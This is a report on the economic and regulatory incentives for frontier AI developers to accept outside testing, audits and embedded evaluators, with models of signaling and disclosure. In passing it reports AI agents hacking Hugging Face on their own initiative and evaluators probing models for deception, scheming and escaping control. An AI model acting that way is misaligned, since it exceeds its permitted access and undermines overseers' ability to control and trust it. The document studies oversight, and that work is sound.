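# Commercial incentives for AI developers to cooperate with external oversight

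## What outside oversight of AI developers consists of today

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on their own. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before selling their models, these companies test whether they can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or deceive the people they work for. Since about 2023, governments and a few small research groups have also run their own tests.

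External oversight means testing, auditing or inspection of a developer by people it does not employ, from government or private bodies. In the United States, nearly all of it is voluntary for the developer. An outsider who wants to examine an unreleased model needs the company's permission, and usually its computers and some of its staff's time. Cooperation means giving outsiders access, information and time beyond what the law requires, and acting on what they find. The definition includes acting on findings because a company can grant access and then ignore the problems found. Because companies choose whether to cooperate, how much they do so depends on the burdens and benefits to them.

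Outside oversight of AI developers today takes four forms: government testing before release, private evaluation of models, audits of a company's practices, and embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. What outsiders can see and publish varies a good deal among these forms, but they can almost never stop a release.

### Government testing before release

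In the United States, outside oversight of AI developers is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

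In one early case with public results, the American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, each independently tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024. They tested its biological capabilities, its cyber capabilities, its software and AI development capabilities, and how well its safeguards held up. Four weeks after the release, they published a long technical report with their methods and findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

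In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and the agreements can cover models with reduced safeguards, according to a summary of the announcement in The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Reducing safeguards helps testers find out whether a model is able to fulfil dangerous requests it would normally refuse. The testing will take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This probably improves the tests, since testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, but it makes the results less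 useful to outsiders such as customers and insurers, who cannot read them.

The White House then tried to make this testing more regular. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework defining which models the government would review. Companies would submit those models "up to 30 days" before public release. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory license or preclearance. On August 4 officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules are no way to regulate the most important technology in the world.

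Neither the agreements nor the framework gives the government a veto, but it has other powers. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which according to Forlini effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. In July the government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model. The government did not have to compel either company, but a developer that has just seen a rival's products disappear from sale has a reason to cooperate, so "voluntary" does not fully describe its cooperation.

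### Private evaluation and audits

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and how they might escape control. Typically, a developer gives such a group access to a model shortly before release, often for days or weeks, and the group reports on the model's behavior. METR published a summary of one such evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22, 2026. The evaluator sees the model and perhaps some supporting documents, but sees little of how the company trained the model or what staff said to one another when a test went badly.

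An audit examines the company more than the model, checking whether the company follows its own safety procedures and whether its evidence supports its claims. The closest practice in regular use is METR's review of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared non-public material relevant to its claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR published its view that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. An outside reviewer can therefore publicly disagree with a company but cannot force it to respond.

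Outside reviews of AI developers today fall somewhat short of audits. A financial auditor checks accounts against standards that someone else wrote, but no equivalent standards exist for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that audits will provide assurance, meaning independent evidence, given to someone who relies on it, that a system or company meets stated requirements. Without agreed requirements, a clean report is mainly evidence that a competent reviewer found nothing they considered alarming.

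Six companies have promised audits anyway. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a very short document setting out four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use.
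- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The auditor is the only outside party in this scheme, and it reports to a committee of the company's own board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they will write much of what they are audited against. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and no legal penalty for signatories that ignore it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does leave room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the pact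 was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he named no members.

### Embedded evaluators

The newest form of oversight is ongoing, employee-like access for a team of outsiders. It grew out of an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents had, on their own initiative, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on every frontier developer to grant such access and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside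 evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, permanently, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

Embedded evaluators can see much that ordinary evaluators cannot. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to employees directly, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. This lets them check whether a company keeps its promises between releases, when much of the risk may arise.

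METR was the first to receive this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of the work on October 15 and also named SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions of sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

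The comparison with banking overstates METR's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The argument about authority seems right, and it would hold even if METR acted with complete integrity. The argument about independence is harder to settle, because the ties are real but METR has still publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reporting.

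Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, or at least $400 million a year combined if spread evenly. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, though it maintains that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture does not fit these criteria well, because it draws its evaluation fees from Anthropic and builds part of its business on Anthropic's product. Public money would help, as would a pooled fund that all developers paid into, with someone else choosing the evaluators.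 Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

OpenAI promised the same thing but has so far delivered less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Ten days after Amodei's essay, the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot.

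*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail a pilot in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, spend six weeks on site from early December studying OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves each participant and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and the public version may not include anything about models used only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

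Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers these terms and those for two other organizations, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its priorities within that run. Goodfire, which examines the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

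Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge, which is hard to dispute on the published terms. The two companies differ widely on access but less on publication, where each keeps a say over what an evaluator may publish. OpenAI's rule is more loosely drawn, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public information.

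### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the main American statute. It applies most fully to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. However, a company that includes outside testing in its framework must do that testing until it publishes a revised framework. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

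New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows the California model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one accepted way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign the code and has to show compliance by other means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a model, evaluate it, impose fines and, in serious cases, order its withdrawal from the European market.

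Much outside oversight is therefore voluntary. American law does not require a developer to submit models to CAISI, admit METR, honor the accord or let anyone read its internal messages. In Europe, a company that signed the code must undergo some outside evaluation, but this falls far short of hosting a resident team with the right to publish. A developer that ended all its embedded programs would break promises and might have to amend its published framework, but it would probably not break any law.

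### What cooperation costs a developer

Delay is the most obvious drawback of outside oversight for developers. Thirty days of government review is a long time in a market where rivals release models every few weeks, and Anthropic's experience in June shows that a review can end with a product taken off sale. OpenAI's principle of allowing time to fix problems before publication means that evaluators do some of the waiting, the public learns of flaws later, and the company keeps more control over its schedule.

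Staff time is a less visible part of outside oversight. Employees have to agree on the scope of an assessment, answer the evaluators' questions, check drafts for confidential information and decide which statements the company will attest to. Disputes at OpenAI can reach its executives and the board's safety committee. The researchers who can best explain a training run to an outsider are often the ones the company most wants working on the next run.

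A leak could do far more harm. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it cannot share publicly, and an embedded evaluator may see both. METR now has people working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up charges on it. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026).

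Finally, the evaluators may find a problem, and a published finding can reach customers, regulators, investors and opposing lawyers at the same time. The company will then have helped produce evidence against itself. Many features of OpenAI's agreements, including the attestation rule and the omission of internal models, limit this risk, but they also limit how much the public benefits from the evaluations.

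All of these costs rise as a company becomes more valuable. A month's delay loses more sales when monthly sales are larger, a stolen training method is worth more to the thief, and a bad report can wipe out more of the company's value. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu noted, and in the same document the company warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. But a company worth that much also has more to lose from a disaster that an outsider might have caught, and more customers who want a reason to trust it. It is unclear whether developers will cooperate more or less with outside overseers as the stakes rise.

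## Why a profit-seeking developer might accept outside checks

A company that cares only about profit may still want outsiders to inspect it, because its customers can't judge the safety of its models for themselves. A hospital choosing between two AI models can try both on its own paperwork and see which works better. But it can't easily find out whether either model would help a stranger make a pathogen, or whether the developer ignored a warning sign during training. Economists call this gap between what sellers and buyers know "information asymmetry."

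### When buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen in such a market, using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality and is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

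In Akerlof's example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. With full information, buyers who had the money would buy them all. But if buyers see only the price, and the price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars sell.

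The market for AI has not collapsed, because buyers can see much of what they are paying for, such as speed and accuracy. But if they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they won't pay extra for safety, and the careful developer can't recover what it spent on it. Akerlof also noted that the returns to good quality in such markets go mostly to sellers as a group. A developer that tests thoroughly makes AI in general look slightly more trustworthy, and its rivals share the benefit.

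*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this argument in an experiment. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. When the researchers revealed each system's accuracy, one of two measures of its quality, people's choices improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. So even incomplete information can help buyers a good deal. However, the information concerned ordinary accuracy, so the experiment gives little idea of how buyers would respond to information about a rare disaster.

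Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. A guarantee against disaster is worth only what the guarantor can pay, and a brand disciplines a seller only if customers notice its failures. Outside inspection, by contrast, can find a problem before anyone is hurt.

### Proof that is costly to fake

A safe developer can stand out by doing something too expensive for an unsafe one to copy, which economists call costly signaling. Suppose customers would pay an extra $500 million a year to a developer they believed was safe. Admitting evaluators costs a safe developer $100 million in staff time and delay. An unsafe developer pays the same $100 million, plus $600 million in repairs and lost sales once the evaluators publish their findings. The safe developer comes out $400 million ahead. The unsafe one would lose $200 million even if it collected the full premium,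 so it keeps the evaluators out. Customers can then reasonably treat admitting evaluators as evidence of safety.

This works only if the evaluators can find problems and are free to publish them. A developer that can choose friendly evaluators, narrow their scope or redact their conclusions avoids most of the $600 million cost, so an unsafe company can afford the signal too. Posting a safety policy on a website costs even less. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy without checking them very carefully. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

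A certificate can also be less credible when the company being assessed pays for it. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Dranove and Jin explain that competition among certifiers may make this worse, because sellers can shop around for the best result. Anthropic's payments to Accenture raise the same concern, and so does OpenAI's power to approve each person who assesses it.

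### When silence counts as bad news

According to a more ambitious argument, nearly every developer will eventually accept inspection, because customers will assume the worst about any that refuse. Imagine five developers with safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, which only they know. If all stay silent, customers treat each as a 6, the average. The developer with a 10 therefore reveals its score. The average of the other four is 5, so the developer with an 8 reveals its score too. The average then drops to 4 and later to 3, which leads the developers with a 6 and a 4 to reveal theirs in turn. Only the developer with a 2 has nothing to gain from revealing its score. Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

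In practice, many sellers stay silent. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result, and several look doubtful for frontier AI.

The argument that sellers will disclose voluntarily because buyers assume the worst about silence rests partly on the assumption that disclosure costs nothing. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure can survive a small cost as long as no seller would do worse by paying to disclose than by letting buyers assume the worst. But an AI developer's costs can be large, since a published finding may become evidence in court. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports workshop participants' suggestion that, without some legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk.

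Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Otherwise they can't tell concealment from ignorance, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work. This is a serious problem for AI because methods for measuring the worst risks are still unsettled. A developer that discloses nothing may not know how large its risks are or, worse, may prefer not to find out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises a similar worry, that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely.

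Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people with private information revealed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the people they were dealing with were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Real shoppers have made the same mistake. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing did not disclose the fat content. The fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the labels appeared, which would not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst.

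Finally, disclosure can hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. The safest AI developer faces a similar problem if its model carries a small chance of catastrophe, because disclosing that risk might lead customers to buy less AI from every developer.

The record on transparency fits these doubts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they publish, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which suggests that they wanted to avoid a bad score but had little reason to earn an outstanding one. The index covers much besides safety, but a fall that large is hard to reconcile with customers treating silence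 as an admission. I expect unraveling would work better if every large customer asked every developer the same question, because a refusal would then stand out.

### The developer's calculation

Whatever the mechanism, a profit-seeking developer will cooperate with outside overseers if

A + L + H > D + C

where A is the revenue that depends on assurance, L is the losses it avoids because outsiders catch problems early, H is the gain from easier hiring, D is the revenue it loses to delay, and C is the cost of disclosure, including staff time, security and damaging findings. Strictly, A and D should count the profit on those sales and not the sales themselves, but revenue is simpler to follow.

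The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, 3% of which depends on assurance. Outside checks lower the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and such an accident would cost a year's revenue. Easier hiring is worth $50 million, delay costs 2% of revenue, and disclosure costs $150 million. The first column below shows the result, and the others show three versions of the same company with revenue of $50 billion a year.

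| $ million a year | $10bn revenue | $50bn, same proportions | $50bn, 5% depends on assurance | $50bn, delay costs 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue that depends on assurance (A) | 300 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Avoided losses (L) | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Hiring gains (H) | 50 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total gains | 450 | 2,250 | 3,250 | 2,250 |
| Revenue lost to delay (D) | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
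| Cost of disclosure (C) | 150 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Total costs | 350 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 2,750 |
| Gains divided by costs | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 0.82 |

Growth alone does not change the decision, because if gains and costs both grow fivefold, their ratio stays at 1.29. The case for cooperation gets stronger if the new customers are mostly banks and hospitals that insist on outside checks. But if rivals start releasing models so quickly that each week of delay costs twice as much, the company should shut the evaluators out. The decision therefore depends on both customers' demands and the cost of delay.

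In practice, the costs and gains of cooperation would not all grow in proportion to a company's sales. Desks and staff time for six evaluators cost about the same however much the company sells, so growth favors cooperation. But the losses a company avoids can't exceed what it is able to pay, a limit lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Admitting evaluators also wins fewer customers once every rival does it, although refusing may then lose some.

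Cooperation is also a matter of degree, and a developer will look for the least demanding form of oversight that still wins the sales. If customers can't tell a six-week pilot from permanent access with a right to publish, they give the developer no commercial reason to offer permanent access and publication rights.

### How safety spending can pay for itself

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one way a developer could earn back what it spends on safety. One developer sells access to a model to several competing businesses, or deployers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, and the developer pays nothing directly.

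The game has four steps. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer over the access fee. Each deployer decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data, and finally the deployers compete for customers. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty from accidents, N is the effective amount of safety data from the developer and deployer combined, and β is how quickly accidents decline as N grows. More data always reduces accidents, but each addition reduces them by less than the one before.

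The developer recovers its spending on safety through the fees it charges deployers. A safer model saves each deployer money, and the two bargain over how to split the savings. Suppose extra training by the developer would spare each of ten deployers $1 million of their own training. If the developer has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it can raise its fees by $5 million in total. It would therefore refuse to spend $6 million on the training, even though the deployers would save $10 million. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for it, but each bargains alone. This is why Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little even to maximize the industry's profits.

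Deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs let each one take sales from its rivals. But stiffer competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety work, and in parts of the model total investment falls as a result.

Tsoy also considers fines and compulsory audits, in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety and checks that companies meet it. The audits never lower total safety investment in the model, and they raise it when the minimum is demanding enough. Higher fines for accidents also increase investment. Audits and fines both reduce profits, and a minimum that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market. Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fee the developer charges deployers, which rises to cover the liability. These results all assume perfect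 enforcement.

Voluntary outside evaluation has no role in the model, because deployers in it already know how much the developer has invested in safety when they bargain over the fee. In practice they usually don't know, which is the problem Akerlof described. Together, the two arguments give evaluators a commercial role, since customers will pay for safety they can see and evaluators can help them see it.

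Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which limits how far the model applies to frontier developers. In the model, the developer invests because deployers suffer from accidents and will pay for fewer. A travel agency suffers no special loss if someone on another continent uses the same underlying model to design a virus, so it won't pay a higher fee to prevent that. The cost formula also suits frequent, minor errors that decline smoothly with more training data. A developer could therefore do everything this market rewards, and produce a polite and reliable chatbot, without letting anyone test whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

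### The wider case for markets and the externality objection

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the case more generally. They argue that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can all reward safer AI, provided developers disclose risks in a standard form that outsiders can compare. Uncertainty about risk discourages businesses from adopting AI, so a developer that reduces it should be able to sell more. Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment as

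RAV = E − λσ

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E is the expected return, σ measures how uncertain the return is, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Take a buyer with a λ of 1 who expects to make $10 million from a project. If σ is $6 million, the project is worth $4 million to that buyer. If a credible audit reduces σ to $2 million, it is worth $8 million, although the AI itself is no better. The buyer should be willing to pay up to $4 million more. But Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that λ is low when people are excited about AI, and then assurance is worth much less.

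Examples from other industries are encouraging but don't quite fit AI. Zoom hired outside security firms and improved its encryption after its flaws drew scrutiny during the pandemic, but those were ordinary product security flaws, which Zoom's own users had reason to care about. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost BP $65 billion, investors pressed the company to disclose more and change its practices. With some AI risks, pressure that came only after a disaster would be too late.

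The main objection concerns externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction and are not reflected in its price. In the formula above, E counts only the buyer's own returns unless someone adds the harm to others. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. It would therefore turn down a safety measure that cost $100 million a year and removed the risk entirely, even though the measure would prevent ten times that amount in expected damage. The developer would make the same choice even if it knew the odds exactly.

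This objection seems right to me for the most severe risks, and Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. It is weaker against the claim that markets can help. Governments can use liability, fines or purchasing rules to make developers bear more of the cost. Commercial demand might also pay for evaluators, secure facilities and routines for giving outsiders access, all of which also help in studying severe risks. I am unsure how much of this would transfer, since an auditor who checks how a company stores customer data may know nothing about pathogens.

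### Four tests of a commercial force

The arguments above suggest four questions to ask about any commercial pressure on developers:

- Has money or a contract moved? Customers and investors can easily say that they value safety, just as a developer can easily publish a policy. A lost sale, a higher premium or a signed requirement is better evidence.
- Does the force reach frontier developers, or only deployers? An agency that pays for its chatbot's mistakes may respond by adding its own filters, without asking anything of the company that trained the model.
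- Does it reward outside checks on severe risks, or only ordinary product security? A buyer may insist on a certificate for data protection and never ask whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.
- Does it grow with the stakes? A reward that stays fixed while the cost of delay rises with revenue will eventually be too small to matter.

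## What business customers ask for and pay for

Business customers are better placed than most buyers to demand outside checks. They employ lawyers and security specialists, they negotiate contracts, and some developers depend on them for most of their income. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year.

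### How a large company buys a model

Suppose a bank wants an AI model to help its staff review loan applications. The purchase usually begins with a long security questionnaire, in which the bank's security team asks the developer about encryption, employees' access to customer data, past breaches and recovery from outages. Banks have asked software suppliers most of these questions for years. The main new question for AI is whether the developer will train its models on the bank's data.

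The developer answers many of the questions by supplying certificates and auditors' reports. Lawyers for both sides then negotiate a contract that sets how the developer may use the bank's data, how long it may keep the data, how much downtime the bank will tolerate and who pays if something goes wrong. In a pilot, a few teams try the model on real loan files while the bank measures errors, time saved and cost. When the contract comes up for renewal, the bank looks at those figures again and compares the price with what rivals charge.

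Business customers don't normally ask for outside testing of severe risks at any step in this process. The natural place to ask would be the questionnaire, where they could add one question about who other than the developer has tested the model and whether those testers were free to publish their findings.

Advice to buyers concentrates on matters other than external oversight. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests that they ask which data the provider keeps, whether any person can read it, who holds the encryption keys and which countries' authorities could access the servers. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, tells customers to avoid long contracts, consider several models and watch prices. This is sensible advice for a company protecting its own data and budget,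 but a developer could satisfy all of it without admitting any external evaluators.

### What the certificates cover

American business buyers most often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the accountant might check whether the supplier closed the accounts of a sample of former employees on time.

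ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, deals more directly with AI safety. It requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign people responsibility for them, audit itself and correct faults. An outside certifier checks that the company does this. But the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a developer could earn the certificate while selling a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses, provided it had followed its own process for assessing that risk.

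Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google's cloud business, which sells the Gemini models to companies, has one too. Both of them and OpenAI also supply SOC 2 reports, so these reports help buyers rule out a careless start-up but don't help them choose among the leading developers. Buyers may also come across AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents that is tied to insurance.

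SOC 2 is still the best precedent for the view that commercial pressure can get AI developers to cooperate with external oversight. American law doesn't generally require it, but software companies pay for it because many customers won't sign without it. This works partly because a breach at a supplier hurts the customer, which may have to notify its own clients and pay fines. The shared criteria also let thousands of buyers ask for the same report, so a supplier's cost per sale falls as its sales grow.

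Once there were agreed criteria, a developer could reuse an audit of severe risks in the same way, but customers would suffer little of the harm the audit might prevent.

### Why few companies pay for independent assessment

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* examines why demand for independent assessment falls short of the value the nonprofit sees in it. The study, published in March 2026, drew on a 2025 workshop. One participant came from Armilla, which sells AI insurance, and Armilla's summary of the study is more detailed than the nonprofit's. I would treat the findings as the judgment of informed people, several of whom would gain from a larger market, and not as a measurement of what companies buy.

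According to the study, three things create demand: commercial advantage, regulation and liability. None of them is yet strong enough. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, lists the five obstacles it identifies:

- Many companies outside finance and healthcare have little idea of what could go wrong with the AI they use.
- Some that understand the risks don't know that independent assessors exist.
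- Rules differ from place to place and keep changing, so companies wait before spending money.
- Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents.
- Developers already have testing teams of their own, which can make outsiders look unnecessary.

Lack of awareness explains a good deal about deployers but very little about frontier developers. OpenAI already knows about METR. Its reasons for limiting access are closer to the last two on the list, and a campaign to raise awareness would affect it only through its customers' questions. Partnership on AI expects demand from purchasers and the public to give developers some reason to give more access, but adds that access may need more direct action by governments.

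A poll at a follow-up workshop in Glasgow supports the same conclusion. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Pratt attributes this largely to weak market incentives. Asked which policies would help most, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for companies that undergo assessment. The sample is small and consists of people with an interest in the subject, but these people work on assurance, some of them sell it, and they chose legislation most often.

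Assessors also told Pratt's group that monitoring after deployment is the service customers request least. Customers mostly want a check before launch. That is discouraging for embedded evaluators, who keep working between releases.

Surveys suggest that buyers instead want reliable, secure models that protect privacy, raise productivity and lower costs. In the first half of 2026, the research firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Its *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% named reliability, including a model's tendency to make things up, as a top challenge, and 53% named privacy and security. The leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Futurum sells this research and advises technology companies, and it published the figures on a page that a language model wrote and no editor checked,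 so small differences between them mean little. A survey also can't measure demand for something it didn't offer as an answer. But the overall findings are plausible, since all four concerns affect the buyer's own business.

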